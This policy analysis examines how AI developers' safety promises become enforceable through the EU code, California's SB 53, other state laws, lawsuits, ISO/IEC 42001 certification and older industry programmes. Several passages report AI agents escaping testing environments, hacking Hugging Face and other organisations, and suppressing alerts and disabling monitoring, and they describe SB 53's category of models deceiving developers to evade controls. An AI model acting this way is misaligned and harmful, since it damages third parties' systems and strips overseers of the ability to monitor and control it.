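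Meta already had a public safety framework when it refused the code, so it had done what the chapter's first commitment requires. Mistral signed all three chapters, yet got an F for its framework in the July 2026 Safety Index. Meta's written policy on stopping dangerous work may even be stricter than that of Anthropic, which signed the code. The version of Meta's policy that Bengio and colleagues tabulated includes a promise to stop development at the top of its risk scale, while Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause the year after it signed. In practice, though, Meta could be slower than Anthropic to decide that a model is that dangerous.

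Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). That makes OpenAI easier to check against the code than Meta is, but OpenAI may have followed these practices before it signed.

The incidents of 2026 also don't show whether signing made developers safer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had signed the safety chapter a year earlier, so signing was not enough to prevent serious failures. But they were also running some of the most capable models in the world, which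 gave them more chances to fail, and they might have had worse incidents without the code.

Even a thorough comparison of Meta with the signatories could find only a small difference, because the Act imposes the same legal duties on both. The code's own effect would be whatever signatories do beyond those duties.

The AI Office is best placed to measure that. It receives the signatories' full frameworks and model reports, and it can require the same information from Meta. Most of those documents are confidential, so outsiders will depend on the office to publish what it finds.

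## State laws in the US: when a company's own promise becomes enforceable

The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they signed the code of practice. The United States has no federal law like it, so several states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each of the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't limit how much risk a developer may take.

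In the findings that open *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. SB 53 turned the main promise of the Seoul summit into a legal duty, including for companies that never made that promise.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

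| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
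| Run an anonymous reporting channel for staff | No | Yes |
| Face the law's civil penalty | No | Yes |

Surprisingly, the penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk (last row). An employee could still sue a smaller developer for retaliation.

### What a large developer owes

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and the management of risks from models that only its own staff use. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

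When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security if published, but it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

#### Incidents

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

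1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

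A catastrophic risk is the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These definitions leave a large gap. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody gets hurt and the damage is modest, the developer may not have to report it to California unless the agent also deceived the developer.

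The public won't see the individual reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have good reason to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

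The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist. An engineer who comes across a problem outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

#### Penalties

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, hides an incident or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, compared with a maximum of 3 percent or more under the AI Act. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

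### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, while another's promises only to consider outside testing. Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. Only the first developer has violated SB 53, and it could owe up to $1 million. It therefore has a legal reason to adopt the second developer's wording.

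A company still can't leave out thresholds or outside assessors altogether, because both are among the ten required topics. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. That makes it harder to weaken the framework unnoticed, though a company could apparently change a rule, release a model under the new rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

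California's SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company therefore can't escape the ban by making its bold promises in a voluntary document and its cautious ones in the binding document. If it claimed to have a voluntary safeguard that it had never built, it could still face a penalty. Anthropic has used separate documents since December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed its general promise to pause from the voluntary document.

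None of these provisions sets a minimum level of safety. A company can lower its standards as long as it does so openly, covers every topic and follows whatever remains.

Nobody has shown how strong the incentive is in practice. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic didn't mention legal exposure among its main reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

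### New York, Illinois and the question of auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly follows California's approach. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a common rule, because courts, not each company, would have decided what was unreasonable. The final law dropped the ban.

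What remains of New York's law is still stricter than SB 53 in places. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. When an incident falls under both laws, developers will probably report it to both states within 72 hours.

Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These could matter more than a bigger fine, because an auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it ran the tests it promised, which an attorney general can't easily tell from a public framework.

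The auditor is the weak point, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Officials can also miss problems in a published audit, as happened under New York City's hiring law.

SB 53 requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't set rules for who may do that work. California addressed this gap in September 2026 with two measures. SB 813 concerns independent verifiers, which are outside organisations that assess AI models and their developers. AB 1405 concerns AI auditors and grew out of a 2025 proposal for a public register of them. But if a company's framework promises little, the company can easily pass an audit, even by an excellent auditor.

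### Accusations that OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least twice. In February 2026 it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model misbehaving on its own, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

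This is a predictable difficulty with enforcing a company's own rules. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then had a strong interest in reading it narrowly. A court wouldn't have to accept that reading, but it would have to work out what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

The September accusation was simpler because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, but hadn't published them for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer whose framework didn't include such assessments might not have had to publish any.

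Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project couldn't seek one itself, since only the attorney general can.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face and a series of related incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, named on its first page: the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances.

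#### What the state alleges

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, deliberately left off the safeguards its public products have, and used a testing environment with exploitable flaws. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

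OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not a count of successful cyberattacks.

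California had been investigating OpenAI since September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing that investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

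#### Does the case rest on OpenAI's own promises?

Part of the state's case depends on what OpenAI chose to tell the public. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety work. The company had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in *sandboxes*, isolated environments secure enough to stop a model from reaching the outside world. If those assurances were false, OpenAI could lose this part of the case.

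The California Attorney General also says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That is a somewhat different argument, since a policy that customers never saw can't have misled them. But breaking such a policy could help show that the company knew what precautions it needed.

In its nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and that the potential harm outweighed any social value in testing unsafely. The claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could face it too.

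The wording of SB 53 suggests why the older laws were more useful here. Its reporting duty and its rule on misleading statements mostly concern catastrophic risks, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't kill anyone or cause a billion dollars in known damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so complying with it doesn't exempt a company from older laws.

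A later incident comes closer to what SB 53 covers. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles the law's fourth kind of critical safety incident, but it would count only if the agents had used deception and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

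#### What the state wants, and how OpenAI answers

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, though. In a case over pelvic implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on advertising, because the court counted the company's many misleading communications separately.

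The other remedies may matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and the suit would force it to set up monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such a court order would give OpenAI safety duties that it never agreed to and that its competitors don't have.

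OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The first point is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. But neither point rebuts the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, although the improvements since July could affect what a judge orders.

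The state drew heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, which could lead other developers to disclose less. But Bonta also complained about obstruction, so a company that withholds information may end up in court too. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the case was first reported.

### Promises to customers and investors

California's suit is one example of a broader legal route. Under consumer law, a company that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it may have deceived its customers, even if nothing required the practice. Kelley Drye made this argument about the White House commitments in 2023.

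The Federal Trade Commission generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. "We test every model with outside experts before release" could meet that standard if it were false, particularly if business customers chose the product because of it. "We take safety seriously" probably couldn't, because nobody can show that it is false. Like SB 53, consumer law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise less and in vaguer words.

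Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The Commission could use this power against any developer that broke a public promise, but investigating them doesn't mean it has accused them of deception.

States have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under Florida's deceptive practices act, and at least eight states had sued the company by November over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and other users. Those suits mostly concern everyday products rather than catastrophic risks, but they show that state officials are willing to use consumer law against a frontier developer.

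Private groups can try the same route. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs argue in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to.

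The groups sued full signatories of the EU code together with Meta, which refused to sign, and the owner of xAI, which signed only part of it. Signing a safety standard didn't keep a company out of court, though it might help show that it took reasonable care.

#### Investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must also file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains a materially false claim, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements the company makes later, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

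Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and its shares fall when a newspaper reveals that the developer released its last three models without those tests. Investors could sue to recover their losses, which could run to billions of dollars, far more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. They would have no case if the statement had warned that the company sometimes skipped such tests.

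Securities law therefore gives companies more reason to disclose a risk than to reduce it. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The disclosure protects the company from a claim that it hid the risk but doesn't reduce it.

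#### A promise to the attorney general

A developer can also make a binding promise directly to a regulator. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave its non-profit foundation one year to add a director who didn't sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline.

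*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum because only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. Even so, OpenAI kept the promise, perhaps because it was precise, had a deadline and was owed to an official who could enforce it.

### What signing still adds

SB 53 treats companies that signed the Seoul commitments the same as those that didn't, so adopting a shared text no longer makes much difference to whether California can require a company to have a safety framework and penalize it for violating that framework.

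But a shared standard can still become enforceable through the company's framework. The first of the framework's ten topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If Google's framework promised to meet the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, missing that deadline could also violate SB 53. A company that only took the code "into account" would have no added duty under California law. Adoption therefore matters most when a company copies the standard's firm duties into a document that the state can enforce.

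#### The threat from federal law

Governor Gavin Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Congress passes one, it could override all or part of SB 53. The law expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. For example, if a military contract forbade a company from disclosing something that SB 53 required it to publish, the company would have to follow the contract.

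In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft federal legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress or the courts intervene.

Under SB 53, California's emergency office can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard but doesn't meet it still violates California law.

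If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, a company could again break the promises in its framework without owing California a penalty. Consumer and securities law would probably still apply, unless the override was broad enough to block those claims too. OpenAI would still have to answer to EU regulators if it ignored the EU code, but a developer that didn't operate in Europe would have little besides its own customers and investors to make it keep its promises.

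## ISO certification: a standard adopted for customers

Business customers who can't inspect a developer's safety work can look for a certificate from an outside auditor. The main international standard for certifying AI developers is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. Auditors use it to certify that a company has a working process for managing AI risks, not that its models are safe.

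### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can seek the certificate as well as a company that trains frontier models. An applicant must:

1. decide which parts of its business the process covers;
2. adopt an AI policy and put people in charge of it;
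3. set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
4. assess the risks of its AI systems, including the effects of foreseeable misuse on individuals and society;
5. choose *controls*, meaning measures that reduce those risks, and compare them with a list in the standard's annex;
6. get managers to approve the risks that remain;
7. audit its own work, review the results and correct what went wrong.

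The third step leaves the most important decision to the company, as the Seoul commitments did. An auditor could object if a developer had ignored the danger that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, because the standard covers foreseeable misuse, but would have no basis in the standard for objecting that the developer's limit on that danger was too lenient.

The list of controls is flexible too. A company can leave out any control it judges unnecessary in its own risk assessment, provided it explains why in a *statement of applicability*. Google Cloud acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about its own certificate, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Companies need only share their controls with interested parties "as appropriate", the same phrase that made parts of the Seoul commitments hard to check. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the auditor.

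### How a company gets the certificate, and how it can lose it

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. To get certified, a company hires a certification body, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. Anthropic, for example, got its certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits (Anthropic, 2025).

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs the audits. The auditors first read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for the next stage. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate.

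After that, the auditors return at least once a year for a narrower check and repeat the full audit every three years. Google Cloud's quality management certificate, issued under a different ISO standard, follows the same cycle. Its last cycle ended in June 2024 and its current one ends in June 2027, with surveillance audits in between (EY CertifyPoint, 2026).

If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or won't let the auditors in, the certification body can suspend its certificate, usually for up to six months. If the company doesn't fix the problem in that time, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. The company pays no fine, but it can no longer advertise the certificate. A company can leave the scheme by letting its certificate expire.

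No signatory of the White House or Seoul commitments agreed to this much checking. However, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as it would under Illinois's law. Accreditation helps somewhat, because a certification body that approved everyone could lose its own right to certify. Auditors also see only part of a company's work. EY CertifyPoint also issued an earlier version of Google Cloud's quality certificate, and warned in it that, because of the limits of sampling, the certificate gives no assurance about the company's performance.

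### Which developers hold it

Four frontier developers describe their certification on their own websites. The dates below are announcement dates, except the one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is the date of its first certificate.

| Company | Date | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | The company's AI management system |
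| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Not given | Consumer and business AI products and models |

Google's date comes from Manfra's *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (2024). Microsoft (2025) announced its second certificate in July. The certificate includes the OpenAI models offered through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so it covers Microsoft's management of models that another company trained.

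OpenAI's certification status is less clear. Its *Security & privacy* page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but doesn't name the auditor or give a date. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products and certificates from July 2026, has no column for ISO 42001. In November, its *Trust Portal*, where customers can request documents, still listed four other ISO standards but not ISO 42001. OpenAI may have been certified after July and updated only one of the three pages. A customer could find out by asking for the certificate.

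CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business and IBM as certified too. IBM's certificate covers its management of the Granite family of open models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Meta, Mistral and xAI aren't on CEPA's list. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* mentions only security and privacy standards, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a security questionnaire. Either company could still hold a certificate that these pages don't mention.

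The companies on CEPA's list all sell AI services to businesses, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. This fits the idea that developers seek the certificate for their customers. Mistral fits less well, because it also sells to businesses but is not on the list.

#### What a clean audit can miss

Microsoft 365 Copilot's second yearly audit found no breaches of the standard and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. This could mean either that Microsoft runs its process very well or that the standard is easy for a large company to meet.

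In July 2026, about eighteen months after it was certified, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still showed the certificate around October 2026. The auditors didn't necessarily fail, because a company can keep its certificate after a serious accident if it investigates and corrects the cause. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as proof that Anthropic had its models under control.

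### Evidence from the environmental standard

Nobody appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes what AI developers do. ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart, is much older, and researchers have used government pollution records to compare certified companies with uncertified ones. The two standards work in much the same way. Each lets a company set its own goals, and an auditor checks how the company manages its work towards them.

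Potoski and Prakash reported in two 2005 studies that certified American facilities complied better and polluted less. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined compliance at more than 3,700 facilities, and *Covenants with Weak Swords* examined emissions at more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution.

Potoski and Prakash tried to remove the selection effect in two ways. They accounted for each facility's past emissions and violations, so they didn't credit the certificate for a good record the facility already had. They also used a statistical model with two connected parts, one predicting which facilities would join and the other estimating how they performed afterwards.

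The second method adjusts for differences that aren't in the records. Suppose two plants have the same size, industry and history of violations, but one has a new manager who cares about pollution, and only that plant joins. The manager would have reduced emissions anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the certificate's effect. To detect such hidden influences, the model tests whether plants that joined despite seeming unlikely to also performed unusually well. If so, something unrecorded probably affected both their decision to join and their performance, and the model subtracts its estimated influence.

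This correction depends on assumptions about how the hidden influences are distributed, which nobody can fully test. Assigning certificates at random would give more convincing evidence, but companies would be unlikely to agree to it.

In a 2007 study of 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec, Philippe Barla found weaker results. Certified mills discharged less organic pollution into the water, but they didn't reduce suspended solids or the volume of waste water. The sample was small and came from one industry, so it doesn't overturn the American findings. But it suggests that certification can improve one part of a company's performance without improving others.

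The American studies are fairly good evidence that a management standard can change conduct even when it sets no limits of its own. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because the facilities were subject to detailed pollution laws and their emissions could be measured in the same units before and after certification. AI developers are subject to few comparable laws, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger their systems pose.

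Better compliance with existing law may be the benefit most likely to carry over. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a certified developer might be less likely to miss California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. There is less reason to expect certification to make a developer hold back a dangerous model, which California's law doesn't require.

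### Do buyers, insurers and investors reward it?

CEPA argues that the certificate reassures corporate customers. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from companies that advertise their own certificates.

According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, a business seeking certification for its own use of Microsoft 365 Copilot can rely on Microsoft's certificate for part of the assessment, though it must still hire an assessor to examine its own controls. This saves the customer some work and gives it a reason to prefer a certified supplier. The overview doesn't show how many customers have chosen Copilot for that reason, or whether any of them paid more.

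Security standards are more firmly established in contracts. Payment-card networks, for example, require businesses that handle card data to meet the PCI DSS standard, and OpenAI complies with it for the parts of ChatGPT that process payments. A developer that stopped complying could lose the business that depends on the standard, which is a much stronger incentive than being able to display a badge on its website.

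#### Public buyers

Governments also make some standards a condition of sale. American federal agencies can generally use only cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, a federal security programme, and Texas has a similar programme. OpenAI offers separate government versions of ChatGPT and its programming interface that meet the requirements of both.

Procurement rules can therefore influence what a frontier developer builds. But these programmes cover how well an agency's data is protected, not whether the model could help somebody carry out an attack. If governments also made a safety standard a condition of purchase, developers would have a strong commercial reason to adopt it.

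#### Insurers

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, predicts that insurers could demand independent evaluations before they sell cover to AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla AI, told the Linux Foundation (2026) that shared criteria make AI systems easier to insure and help underwriters price the risk.

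These are forecasts and arguments, and both men have a stake in them. Brundage's institute campaigns for audits and has received money from the AI Underwriting Company, while Armilla sells insurance for AI. Neither cites an insurance policy that became cheaper because a developer held a certificate.

Insurers of American nuclear plants consider safety ratings when they set premiums, so a similar discount for AI developers is plausible. But an insurer can discount only the risks it is willing to cover, and Anthropic's warning to investors gives reason to doubt that insurers will cover catastrophic incidents.

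#### Investors

Investors don't avoid certified developers. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion after it was certified. Investors were probably paying mainly for expected revenue, though, and the valuation doesn't show whether the certificate added anything. The threat of investor lawsuits gives a company a reason to describe its certificate accurately but little reason to get one.

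Researchers could test whether the market rewards certification by comparing the prices, sales or insurance premiums of similar AI products before and after one of them is certified, but most of those figures are private.

### What the Appia Foundation would add

ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors a way to examine a company's management but no detailed test for a particular model. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 to develop more specific criteria. Appia's initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI confirms in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found Appia.

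Appia plans to publish two layers of specifications. One will translate international standards into requirements and guidance, and the other will help assessors check whether a model, application or process meets them. The specifications will be modular, so each company can assess the part it is responsible for and give the evidence to its customers.

A bank might buy an AI assistant for its loan officers from a software firm that built it on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would provide evidence about the model, and the software firm would add evidence about the assistant. The bank could then focus on how its own staff use the assistant, instead of paying somebody to test the whole system again.

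Reusing evidence saves money, but it could give the bank false confidence. A model that was safe when it could only answer questions may behave differently once the software firm lets it send emails or change customer records. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its advice on outside evaluations and recommends that assessors disclose which system they tested, which tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its capabilities, and how they checked their results. The bank could use those details to judge whether the test resembled its own use of the model.

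Good specifications would also let customers compare developers, because two assessors could apply the same criteria to two models. They wouldn't necessarily make either model safer. The launch announcement doesn't commit members to having their own models assessed, and it includes no penalty if a member's model falls short. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are therefore cooperating on a standard they haven't yet adopted.

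## Chemical and nuclear companies: what membership changed in older industries

American facilities with the ISO 14001 certificate cut their pollution, but outside auditors were checking on them. The American chemical industry set up its own programme without outside auditors. The nuclear industry instead created an institute that inspects every plant, grades it from 1 to 5 and reveals the grades to a gathering of other companies' chief executives. The chemical and nuclear programmes both followed disasters. Although the nuclear programme has the better reputation, there is much better data on the chemical one.

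### Responsible Care after Bhopal

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted it in October 1989.

Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990 (King and Lenox 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Polls also showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so no company could solve this problem alone. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous, such as chemicals.

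Every member of the association had to accept Responsible Care, which had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

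Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other.

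There were still reasons to expect results. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where chief executives could embarrass those whose companies lagged behind, and companies could share methods for cutting waste. Managers might also gradually come to see reducing pollution as part of their job.

#### Comparing members with other chemical companies

King and Lenox tested this with the toxic-emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They used reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

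The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A factory must take emergency action if it spills one pound of arsenic, but the limit for isopropyl alcohol is 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, separately for each year. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. A company's score was an average across its facilities, with larger ones counting for more.

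Companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, better known or concentrated on chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join.

Before 1990, members and non-members reduced their emissions at about the same rate. The table, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates, shows how much faster each group reduced them afterwards.

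| Compared by | Non-members' speed-up per year | Members' speed-up per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10.8 points | 1.7 points | −9.1 points |
| Facility | 13.1 points | 5.7 points | −7.4 points |

The last column gives the difference-in-differences, which is negative in both cases. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than they had before the programme. The facility figures are slightly more favourable to members, whose plants did start improving faster, but the increase in pace was more than twice as large at other companies' plants.

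King and Lenox also measured how quickly each company improved relative to its branch of the industry after 1990. Members again improved more slowly, by a small but statistically significant amount. When they compared each company only with its own record, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that members hadn't improved faster, but cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had slowed them down.

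The results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They may also have already made the cheapest cuts. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it, so comparing the two groups would understate its benefits. Toxic emissions from the whole industry, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period. The study also left out accidents, worker safety and transport, which the codes covered.

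#### What happened once auditors came in

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, replied that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members had to get third-party certification.

This let researchers test whether the lack of auditors had been the problem. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change. Because companies that join may differ from those that don't, the study used *instrumental variables*, factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't affect its pollution in any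 other way. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

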